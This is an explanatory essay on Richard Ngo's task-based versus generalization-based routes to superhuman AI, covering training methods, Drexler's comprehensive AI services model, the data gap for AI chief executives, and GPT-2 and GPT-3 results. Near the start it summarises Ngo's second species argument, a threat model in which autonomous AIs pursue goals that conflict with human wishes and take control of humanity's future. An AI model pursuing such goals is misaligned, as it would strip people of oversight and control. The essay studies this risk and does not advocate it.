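# Generalization-based and task-based routes to superhuman general AI

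## What are the two routes?

The task-based route and the generalization-based route are two ways developers might build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most things. On the task-based route, they build AI that does well at many tasks by optimizing it specifically for each one. On the generalization-based route, they train a system broadly, and it handles new tasks with little or no practice by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, drew the distinction in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on why advanced AI might be dangerous. Ngo expected the generalization-based route to reach general intelligence first.

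The distinction is one part of what Ngo called the second species argument. Humans steer the planet's future largely because of their intelligence, so building something more intelligent puts that position in doubt. Talking to Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo compared our situation to that of gorillas who hear that humans are about to take over the world. The argument has four premises:

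1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would go on to gain control of humanity's future.

The dispute over the two routes concerns premise 1, the premise Ngo was most confident in. He was least confident in premise 2, even assuming premise 1 holds.

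### How developers train AI systems

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training adjusts those weights to improve the network's outputs.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage. For a language model, it usually means predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Given "The capital of France is", training adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more probable. After billions or trillions of such examples, the network has learned grammar, facts and much else that nobody trained it on as a separate task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI capabilities and risks, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

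*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. A developer might train a general model on many radiological images to make it better at radiology. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how developers also use fine-tuning to make a model easier to work with and less likely to produce harmful text.

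In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts some worked examples into the model's input, without changing the model's weights. For example, the user might give ten English sentences, each followed by its French translation, then add an eleventh English sentence, and the model continues the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 this way, typically with 10 to 100 examples, about as many as the input could hold. They called the method one-shot when they gave a single example, and zero-shot when they gave an instruction but no examples.

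*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero was given only the rules and started by playing at random. For each position, its network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure then ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and the program used them to choose its move. The reward at the end of the game was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those from the search. Developers can train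 language models in a similar way wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

*Transfer* is improvement on one task from training on another. Sara Beery told a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that transfer is attractive because it lets a system learn even when data is scarce. For example, a network that has learned to detect edges and shapes in ordinary photographs may need far fewer X-rays to learn what a fracture looks like.

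### Ngo's definitions

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo narrowed this definition to knowing how to do the tasks, whether or not the system has any motive to do them. An AI can gain this knowledge in two ways. Its developers can optimize it for each of many tasks, or it can work out how to do a new task, with little or no training on it, by generalizing from earlier experience.

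Ngo compared the task-based route to electricity. Electricity is powerful and very general, but a household can't use it until someone designs an appliance for each task, such as a lamp, a stove or a washing machine. Similarly, a computer can run any program, but a programmer has to write each one. Ngo put the reinforcement learning systems of 2020 in the same class. They played StarCraft, Dota or Go superbly, but each needed enormous experience of its one game.

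Humans are the model for the generalization-based route. They did not evolve to do accounting, and few practise it as children, but an adult can learn the job in a few years. Ngo's early examples of AI systems on this route were GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The number of tasks a system can do does not show which route produced it. Suppose two systems score equally well on the same thousand tasks, but one practised all of them and the other practised none. The difference between them would show only on a task outside the thousand.

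The training method doesn't determine which route a system takes, either. Reinforcement learning on a single board game is a clear example of the task-based route. But reinforcement learning can also lead to generalization, as with an agent Ngo imagined that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world and then applies the planning skills it acquired there to real work.

### Where does one task end?

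Ngo treated the two routes as ends of a spectrum, mainly because any way of dividing the world into tasks is somewhat arbitrary. The example was AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself and then, according to Ngo, faced human opponents with different strategies and styles. AlphaZero fits the task-based route if playing chess counts as one task, but it could also be said to have generalized from one task to another if beating a copy of itself and beating a human count as separate tasks.

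(The matches that Silver and colleagues reported were in fact against other programs. This makes little difference to the point, since the chess opponent, Stockfish, was a stranger too. Stockfish judged positions by features that people had crafted by hand, and it examined 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games.)

AlphaZero no longer looks general if all board games count as a single task. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of their three games, and Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play* that a network that has learned chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper describes the algorithm used to train all three networks, none of which was general in Ngo's sense.

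So the label depends on how one divides up tasks, but the distance between what a system has practised and what it must now do is less arbitrary. Playing chess against yourself is close to playing against Stockfish on any sensible division. Ngo's prediction was about jobs such as running a company, which AI would have to learn to do well mainly from experience with very different things. That would require it to generalize far better than the reinforcement learning systems of 2020 could.

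A cruder measure for language models is the number of task-specific examples they use. Brown and colleagues placed their methods on a spectrum by this measure. Fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, few-shot prompting uses dozens, and zero-shot prompting uses none. They acknowledged that this count can miss practice a model got during pretraining. A model that translates a sentence with no examples in its prompt may be learning the task on the spot, or it may be recognizing a pattern that appeared many times in its pretraining text.

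### Whose effort counts?

A definition based on how little training a new task requires must also specify how to measure training. Buck Shlegeris and Adam Gleave, two AI safety researchers who commented on Ngo's text, asked whether to count the time that people spend or the time that computers spend. Ngo answered that what matters is how much practice the system itself needs. A system on the generalization-based route would learn a new task from weeks or months of experience, whereas the systems that learned StarCraft needed centuries.

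"Centuries" is close to literal. DeepMind trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, by having many versions of it play one another in an internal league for 14 days. In that time each version got through up to 200 years of play, according to the DeepMind account that the technology site bit-tech quoted. By Ngo's measure, AlphaStar was an extremely slow learner that could practice very fast.

How general AlphaZero appears depends on the measure used. By human effort, it looks impressively general, because the researchers used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games and gave it no expert knowledge of any of them. It also does well by training time, since chess took nine hours, though on more than 5,000 specialized chips. But in those nine hours it played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Of the three measures,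 only Ngo's puts AlphaZero firmly at the task-based end, as Ngo intended.

"Little or no" training is a fairly generous allowance. An AI that needed several months of experience in a company before it could run one would still qualify, as a newly hired executive would. Only practice at the task in question counts, so pretraining does not count against a language model, just as evolution and schooling do not count against the executive. This rule is hard to apply when the pretraining data includes a large part of the internet, because the data may contain many worked examples of the supposedly new task. An outsider then cannot easily tell how much practice the model has had.

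The distinction should matter outside the laboratory because AIs can practice some tasks much more than others. When a task takes little compute to simulate, an AI can practice it for the equivalent of centuries, so it can learn the task even if it learns slowly. Nobody can give an AI centuries of practice at running real companies, and Ngo's argument for the generalization-based route starts from this lack of practice.

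### AGI and superintelligence

Ngo uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean AI that generalizes well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including abstract ones with little data to learn from, such as running a company. He told Filan that this is not a precise definition and that nobody yet understands in mechanistic detail what general intelligence is. People use "general" for at least three abilities: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months rather than hours. Ngo thought these abilities were related, because a system can rely on memorized rules of thumb in a narrow domain but has to "get more out of less" when it faces many environments, long stretches of time or little data.

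Ngo adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and specified what "greatly" means. A superintelligence must do better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally and had no help from other advanced AI. A system could outperform every individual scientist alive and still fall short of this threshold.

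Superintelligence is defined by results, so a vast collection of task-based systems could in principle qualify. But Ngo's definition of AGI requires generalization, so an assembly of narrow systems that matched people at every job on a long list would not be an AGI. Someone who says that only the generalization-based route leads to AGI may therefore be restating the definition rather than making a prediction. It helps to ask instead which route will first match people across the full range of their work, including jobs with little data, because the answer doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

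### Three claims that people run together

"Generalization is the way to general intelligence" can mean at least three things: that broad training can produce general intelligence, that it will do so before the task-based route does, or that the task-based route will never produce it.

Ngo claimed that broad training can produce superhuman general AI, and thought it very likely that people would eventually build AIs that generalize well enough. Ngo explicitly did not rule out the task-based route, allowing that an enormous research and engineering effort, helped by other task-based AIs, might train systems directly to surpass people even at a job like chief executive. But Ngo expected generalizing systems to arrive well before such an effort became feasible.

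Ngo's prediction about which route would come first applies only to general intelligence. The task-based route could still be first at individual tasks, and Ngo was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalization-based route did. A specialized system that beats every general model at one data-rich task is therefore consistent with the prediction. A growing number of such systems would count against it if they spread to broad, data-poor jobs while general models were still failing at them. *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described roughly that future, in which general capability takes the form of an expanding collection of task-focused AI services. Ngo doubted that the approach would scale that far.

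These claims should be kept apart because the same evidence can refute one but not another. If developers trained an AI company director entirely by direct practice, that would refute the claim that the task-based route cannot work, but it would refute Ngo's claim only if no generalizing system could already do the job. Cases in the middle of the spectrum are harder to judge. If a system begins with broad pretraining and then practises thousands of separate tasks, its success at those tasks could be credited to either route. Its performance on work unlike any of them would be more telling.

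## What is the case for each route?

Ngo's case for the generalization-based route is based on jobs that offer an AI too little practice. Ngo expected the task-based route to go a long way where data is plentiful, as it is for driving and playing Go. With the right training data, it might even automate most of the tasks involved in medicine, law and mathematics. But Ngo thought running a company offered too little practice for this approach. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its rivals and the governments it deals with, and on how all of them will change over the next few decades.

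The argument has five steps:

1. To train an AI directly for a job, developers need a large amount of practice data, either from a simulation or from records of people doing the job.
2. A company's circumstances are too broad to simulate, and too few people have been chief executives for their records to fill the gap.
3. People still do the job well with little practice at it, because they reuse skills and knowledge from other tasks.
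4. AIs could do likewise if developers trained them on tasks with plenty of data, even tasks quite unlike the job itself.
5. AIs of this kind will exist well before anyone manages to train a chief executive directly.

Scarce data alone is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion about timing, because it makes direct training hard without making generalization any easier. Both routes could stall at the same job. Ngo was optimistic about generalization largely because of the example of humans, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 as early support.

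### How big is the data gap?

Ngo pointed out that reinforcement learning often takes billions of training steps, even for tasks much simpler than running a company. AlphaStar's 200 years of StarCraft, for example, come to about 6 billion decisions at one decision a second, or about 10 million games at ten minutes each. Nearly all of those games end in a clear win or loss.

A rough count of chief executives might start from 500 large American companies over 50 years or, more generously, 50,000 listed companies worldwide over 20 years, assuming each executive stays for seven years.

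| | One AlphaStar version | 500 companies, 50 years | 50,000 companies, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | up to 200 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Finished attempts | about 10 million games | about 3,600 tenures | about 140,000 tenures |

Together, chief executives have far more years of experience than AlphaStar did, but far fewer finished attempts. AlphaStar played about 3,000 games for every tenure at a large American company, or about 70 for every tenure on the generous count. A tenure also has no agreed score. A rise in the share price, for example, may be due to a predecessor's investment or a fall in the price of oil.

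Records of a chief executive's work are also thin. AlphaStar's training data included every move and everything the program could see when it made the move, while outsiders know only a chief executive's speeches, annual reports and a few large decisions each year. AlphaStar could also try a bad strategy, lose, and immediately start another game, but nobody can rerun a company's last decade to test a different decision.

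If a few thousand companies recorded every meeting and message of their executives, detailed records of executive work would become less scarce within a few years. But there would still be little data on whether the executives' strategies worked, because a strategy can take a decade to succeed or fail.

A simulation would avoid the wait, but it would need employees, customers, rivals and regulators who behave like real ones. A developer who could build one would already have software that imitates people across a very wide range of situations, which is much of the goal of the generalization-based route. So I think Ngo's claim about scarce data is right, though the small number of chief executives isn't quite the reason.

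### Does the human example carry over?

Humans are the main evidence that experience on one set of tasks can prepare a mind for a very different set. Ngo described two stages of training. Evolution gave humans rapid learning, sensory and motor processing, and social skills. Childhood then tuned those skills in each person and added language and a detailed knowledge of modern society. Almost none of this training involved the work that adults do for a living.

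Ngo gave two reasons why humans can make great progress in years or decades, without waiting for evolution. Abstraction lets people see the structure that different situations share, so they don't have to learn each one separately. Communication and an understanding of other minds let them pass on what they have found.

The example proves that generalization on this scale is possible, but is weaker evidence about how easily developers can reproduce it. New chief executives have usually spent decades working in companies, often running a part of one, so their earlier experience is closer to the job than the comparison with evolution and childhood suggests. Even so, a few decades is much less practice than AlphaStar had.

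A bigger problem is that humans are a single example of generalization succeeding. Chimpanzees also evolved to find food, avoid predators and deal with rivals, but they haven't learned unrelated skills such as accounting. Ngo acknowledged that humans were fortunate not to have skills too specific to the ancestral environment. Developers could train an AI on many data-rich tasks and end up with skills that work only on those tasks.

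Language models also learn very differently from children. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after about three years. A model might still generalize well after such training, but we can infer little from the human example about how much data it would need.

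Ngo considered the objection that some special feature of human history was essential. For example, early humans may have gone through a social arms race, in which each generation faced cleverer companions and rivals and so gained enough social intelligence to pass on culture on a large scale. Ngo answered that developers could recreate most such features in artificial training environments or in neural networks. AlphaStar's league was already a small arms race, since each version's opponents kept improving. It produced StarCraft players because it rewarded only StarCraft play, so a social version would need to reward social skill.

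Features of the brain itself are harder to copy. Quantum effects in neurons, for instance, would be very difficult to simulate precisely, but Ngo thought the brain operates under conditions too messy for intelligence to depend on such effects.

These answers are fairly convincing against the claim that AI can never generalize as people do. They are less useful for predicting when it might. If some feature of ancestral life turned out to be essential, developers would first have to identify it, and the task-based route would keep improving in the meantime.

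### Drexler's AI services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether general capability has to be in a single system. He starts from a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. An engineer who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

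AI developers routinely separate learning a skill from using it. The learning happens during training, and the product they release can be fixed software that learns nothing more. They can also pool the experience of many copies and transfer a skill by download. The development process could therefore be what masters new tasks, while each product does only its own job.

Drexler then applied this to AI research. If AI will gradually speed up or take over every human task, it will do the same to whatever people still do in AI research. That work divides into loosely connected parts, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers had used reinforcement learning to find better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the software searched through.

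Together, these ideas form the AI services model, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In this model, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, which a collection of services can have if some of them build others.

In Drexler's sketch of how this might work, every task is a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and every service is a tile that covers part of the space. When a request arrives, software represents it as a list of numbers and looks for the nearest services. By 2019, one method for this kind of search could find 100 close matches among more than 10 million entries in milliseconds.

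If no existing system covers the task, the request passes to a service that specializes in training new systems quickly. The first use is slow and expensive, but afterwards a trained system covers that kind of task. Tasks too unusual for the training service go to a broader, more expensive research service, which might search for new network designs, training algorithms and data.

For example, a hospital might want to schedule its operating theatres when no existing service can do so. The software could find a service for a similar task, such as airline scheduling, fine-tune it on the hospital's records, and add the result to the collection. This would be partly transfer, since the new service reuses what the old one learned. Drexler said explicitly that networks trained for similar tasks could serve as starting points, so his model is less purely task-based than Ngo's short summary suggests.

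A narrow service can also have broad knowledge. An excellent translation service might draw on history, psychology and engineering, but would use them only to translate. Drexler expected competition to keep most services focused, because abilities that a task doesn't need cost money to train and run. Designing for one task can also hurt performance at another, as it does with race cars and buses.

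Drexler found it plausible that general learning ability requires human-like learning from open-ended experience. But he argued that developers could confine that learning to the development stage and then extract the skills they wanted for particular products. He mainly objected to the idea that general capability must take the form of a single, self-improving agent. He thought such an agent would be harder to build and riskier than a full set of services, and would offer nothing that the services could not.

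That last claim is partly a matter of definition. Drexler wrote that the "comprehensive" in the model's name is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI, so the model covers every useful ability. But the definition doesn't settle whether coordinated services would reach a given ability sooner, or more cheaply, than one broad system.

### Can a set of services run a company?

In the AI services model, an AI might never serve as chief executive. Drexler expected people to hand over decisions to AI where speed is critical, as in some markets and on battlefields, but to keep making strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time to evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it.

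In comments on the model in 2019, Ngo doubted that this arrangement would last, because a company would have little reason to keep a human chief executive who couldn't improve on the AI's advice. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought a human could stay in charge with little downside, the way a driver follows Google Maps but checks that the road isn't closed.

Keeping a human in the job doesn't solve the data problem, though. To devise better strategies than any executive, an adviser needs the same judgement about the company and its surroundings, and developers still have to find a way to give it that judgement. Services avoid the problem only if strategy can be broken down into smaller tasks that have plenty of data, such as forecasting demand or estimating the cost of a factory.

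Ngo doubted that complex work can be divided neatly among separate services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and update it frequently. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo also expected that a service for coordinating the others would need a broad understanding of the world, which would put much of the system's generality in one component.

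Shah, who summarized Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, drew a similar lesson from the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, researchers had got better results by training one network from raw input to final output than by linking hand-designed parts. Shah still expected services to come before AGI, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power.

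In January 2019, a month before GPT-2 appeared, Ngo also found it plausible that AI services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His 2020 argument is compatible with this if "most jobs" excludes the broadest ones, but it puts far more weight on generalization.

Past progress in AI also favours narrower systems. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, part of a later debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, were solved by systems much less general than people had expected. People may also be overestimating how general a system must be to run a company. However, chess has fixed rules and unlimited practice games, so its history is a better guide to tasks that share those features than to running a company.

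### What about narrow AIs that train other narrow AIs?

The task-based route could speed up if AI services built other services, with narrow AIs becoming very good at quickly training other narrow AIs. New jobs would then no longer require a long human research effort, even though no single system would have to do every job.

If the new AIs inherit weights from earlier ones, though, they are partly generalizing in Ngo's sense, because they reuse what earlier systems learned. Suppose a training system has built an AI that reads contracts and now needs one that handles tax. If the tax AI starts with the contract AI's weights, it retains much of what that AI learned about legal language and so needs less practice, even though both products may be narrow.

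If the tax AI starts from scratch, it needs its own data. The training system might build better simulations to supply it, which could be enough for many tasks. A company is much harder to simulate, although Ngo did not rule out that task-based AIs might one day help people train an AI chief executive directly.

This case shows a weakness in the distinction. If every efficient reuse of earlier learning counts as generalization, the task-based route can succeed only by being inefficient, and Ngo's prediction becomes hard to prove wrong. Ngo's own measure, how much practice the final system needs at the job itself, is more informative. By that measure, if an automated training system could produce a capable company director only by running millions of simulated companies, the task-based route would have succeeded, even if some of the weights came from elsewhere.

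### Why build one system for everything?

Pinker questioned why anyone would want a general AI. He argued that people want the best possible self-driving car, translator and predictor of protein structures, and don't care whether the car could also babysit. He defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so whether a basketball tactic is intelligent depends on whether the team wants to win or lose. On this view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and progress will bring better gadgets rather than an all-purpose superintelligence.

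But different goals can draw on the same knowledge. A driver and a babysitter both need to know that a child may run into the road after a ball. Pinker's definition doesn't specify how much knowledge different goals share, and the case for generalization depends on their sharing a lot.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that intelligence is mostly a vast accumulation of facts, methods and specialized tools, most of them useful in only a few places. If he is right, no small set of general principles can account for most of intelligence. AI would improve much as an economy does, through many modest advances in many fields, and a system that had mastered one field would still have most of the next one to learn.

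One argument for the generalization-based route is that it could cost less when there are many tasks to automate. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, automating any task costs $1 trillion because developers train a new model from scratch each time. In the second, they spend $999 billion on a foundation model, a large pretrained model used as the base for many applications, and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion in both worlds, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion in the first world and about $1.1 trillion in the second.

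More generally, let *s* be the cost of training for one task from scratch, *G* the cost of the foundation model and *a* the cost of adapting it to a task. The foundation model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

*G* / (*s* − *a*).

With the essay's figures, that happens from the second task. If adapting the model cost $900 billion, it would happen only at the tenth task, and the saving could never exceed 10%. If adapting the model cost as much as starting from scratch, it would never happen. The economic case for one broad system therefore depends on how much of what it learns transfers to new tasks. The essay uses an imaginary amount of transfer, and only experiments can show the real one.

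*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also concludes that if most of the cost lies in a shared model, society could go rather quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, whereas Hanson predicted gradual progress. The essay adds that the change might not be very sudden, since generality increased gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Specialized models would still be useful, because large general models cost more to run. A company might adapt a general model to translation and then compress it, keeping only what translation requires. The essay suggests that an AI chief executive, by contrast, might benefit from being as general as possible.

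Large language models also complicate Hanson's view. They need an enormous amount of content, as he would expect, but they acquire it in one broad round of training, and developers don't have to build a separate tool for each subject.

### How has Drexler revised the model?

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after GPT-4 had appeared, Drexler thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had developed very differently from anything the report anticipated. The report described specialized systems providing specialized services, but large language models had shown that a single general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions.

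Drexler responded that generality makes specialization easier. Developers adapt a general model to a role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or prompting, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable. Drexler also noted that practical applications already combined several models, and expected the best general products to do so even for language-only tasks.

Other changes were real concessions. The 2019 report had argued that putting every ability into one agent would be needlessly complex. Drexler now wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument, because they showed how one system could have very broad abilities. He also conceded that general agents seemed easier to build than he had thought, and likely to arrive even if services made them less valuable.

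The revision also changed the role of human-like experience. Models had learned a great deal about the world from data, with little or no learning through action, so long training in simulated worlds looked less necessary than Drexler's report or Ngo's example of an agent trained in such a world had suggested.

These changes make the disagreement about how AIs acquire their abilities much smaller. Drexler accepts that broad training can supply skills for many different tasks, which is the central idea of the generalization-based route. The AI services model is now mainly a view about how people should organize those skills, as many bounded roles that people direct rather than as one agent with open-ended goals. A company that used one language model for its accounts, hiring and legal work would fit both views, provided the model needed little practice at each.

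### What would change each side's mind?

Ngo's argument would look much weaker if broader training stopped reducing the amount of practice a model needs on new tasks. If a model trained on a thousand kinds of work needed as many examples of the next kind as a model trained on ten, there would be little reason to expect the more broadly trained model to reach data-poor jobs first. If training networks from scratch in a simulated company produced good real-world executives, that would also show that Ngo had overestimated the difficulty of direct training.

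Some evidence already counts against Drexler's original expectation, as the revision acknowledges. The remaining claim about organization would be hard to defend if single agents did whole jobs better and more cheaply than coordinated services, and if companies began giving those agents strategic decisions because requiring human approval had become a disadvantage. A product that looks like one assistant would be weak evidence against the claim, because it may run on many separate models.

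Pinker's view would be much weaker if a general system beat the best specialist at the specialist's own task because of what it had learned elsewhere. Even someone who wanted only a good driver would then have a reason to want the broader system. The strongest evidence against Hanson's view would be a single change to a general training method that produced large gains in many unrelated fields at once, without new data or tools for each. Small, separate gains that depended on new data or tools in each field would support his view.

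## What did GPT-2 and GPT-3 show?

When Ngo wrote in 2020, the best evidence that broad training could prepare an AI for unfamiliar tasks came from two language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and described GPT-3 in May 2020. It trained both models only to predict text, then tested them on translation, arithmetic, reading comprehension and many other tasks.

### How can a text predictor translate or add?

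To write a sentence with a language model, software picks a next word that the model rates as probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are often fragments of words.)

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, explained why such a model might learn other tasks. A system that does only one task has to estimate

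*p*(output | input),

the probability of each output given the input. A system that does many tasks has to estimate

*p*(output | input, task),

because the same English sentence might call for a French translation, a summary or a reply. But ordinary language can express the task, the input and the output as a single string of text, such as an instruction followed by an English sentence and its French translation. The translation is then just the continuation of a text. A perfect predictor would translate as well as the people who wrote its training data, provided the text so far made clear that a translation came next.

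Real models are far from perfect predictors, so we need experiments to find out how much they learn this way. Web text does offer plenty of practice at tasks such as translation. Radford and colleagues found passages in GPT-2's training data where people quoted a French phrase and then explained it in English, or complained about the word "perfume" and gave the French word they preferred. A model needs some knowledge of French to predict such passages well, and nobody had to label them as translation exercises.

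A few-shot prompt works by imitating passages like these. For example, a user who wants GPT-3 to add might enter:

> What is 48 plus 31? 79. What is 25 plus 16? 41. What is 52 plus 37?

The model then produces an answer in four steps:

1. It processes the whole prompt as one piece of text, which contains no separate command to add.
2. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. After a single question, another question might be quite likely, as on a school worksheet. After two solved sums, a number is much more likely.
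3. If training has given the model enough skill at addition, "89" gets the highest probability, and the software adds it to the text.
4. The software stops at the end of the answer, and the model retains nothing from the exercise.

The examples may help the model add, or they may only show what form the answer should take. Showing the form can by itself improve accuracy a lot. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Most of GPT-2's errors were sensible next words that could not end the sentence. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 several completed fill-in-the-blank examples, its accuracy rose from 76% to 86%. The examples made clear that the answer was a single final word, but they probably didn't improve GPT-3's understanding of the passages much.

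### Did GPT-2 set records on many tasks?

Radford and colleagues wanted to move away from "narrow experts". They suspected that AI systems generalized poorly because developers trained each one on a single task with a single kind of data. One remedy was to train a system on many labelled datasets at once, but the two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. If a system needs hundreds or thousands of examples to learn one task, it might need hundreds or thousands of tasks to learn to handle new ones. Building that many datasets by hand looked impractical, so they turned to the web.

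OpenAI trained four models on text from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, including the network's weights.

GPT-2 set records on 7 of 8 language modelling datasets without fine-tuning for them. Ngo described it as achieving state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks, but most of its records were for predicting text from a different source, which is hardly a different task. On one dataset, the Penn Treebank, it reached a perplexity of 35.8, against a previous best of 46.5. A perplexity of 36 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 36 equally likely words.

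A few of GPT-2's records were on tests of something closer to comprehension. It chose the missing common noun in a passage from a children's book 93% of the time, compared with 86% for the previous best system and 96% for people. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 71%, up from the previous record of 64%, while people score above 92%. In both tests, the researchers still got the answers by checking which version of the text the model gave the highest probability.

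These results still show transfer. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 beat models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books at predicting those kinds of text. The one dataset where it did much worse than earlier models was also the largest. That fits Ngo's view that direct training works best where data is abundant, but the dataset's sentences were also shuffled, which removed the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using.

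GPT-2 did much worse on tasks that look less like text prediction:

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | nearly 89 for the best trained system |
| Summarizing news (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences; 32.8 for the best trained system |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
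| Translating English into French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

(F1, ROUGE and BLEU all measure how closely a model's output overlaps with answers that people wrote.)

The best of these results was in reading comprehension, where GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But Radford and colleagues noticed that it often relied on simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

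GPT-2's summaries were poor, but they show how a prompt can elicit a task. The researchers added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", to the end of each article. Removing this prompt lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points. With the prompt, the output resembled a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

The ability to translate at all surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than earlier projects of this kind had used. (They called all these tests zero-shot, though their prompts for translation and factual questions included examples. By GPT-3's terminology those two tests were few-shot.)

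OpenAI described GPT-2's abilities at these tasks as rudimentary and acknowledged that it fell short of specialized systems. So Ngo's sentence was accurate about the records but made GPT-2 sound better than it was at really different tasks. The stronger reason for optimism was that performance improved with size. GPT-2, the largest of the four models, answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, and an even larger model could have learned more from the same training data.

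### How much better was GPT-3?

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions on the same amount of text, which let them see how performance changed with size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LAMBADA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Parameters | TriviaQA: zero-, one-, few-shot | LAMBADA: zero-, one-, few-shot |
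|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4, 4, 7 | 43, 22, 22 |
| 1.3 billion | 20, 27, 32 | 64, 58, 57 |
| 13 billion | 42, 51, 58 | 73, 69, 81 |
| 175 billion | 64, 68, 71 | 76, 73, 86 |

Larger models did better with every kind of prompt. On LAMBADA, adding examples to the prompt halved the accuracy of the smallest model but raised GPT-3's by 10 points, so the ability to use examples seems to have improved with size too. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores also rose faster with size than zero-shot scores. On TriviaQA, however, the benefit of examples shrank between the 13-billion and 175-billion models, perhaps because few-shot prompts can't supply facts the model lacks.

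Comparing GPT-3 with the best fine-tuned systems of the time gives a more mixed picture:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Eight varied language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Difficult school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
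| Reading that requires counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The trivia result is impressive because the fine-tuned system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 couldn't look anything up. On most of the other tests, systems trained for the specific task still did much better.

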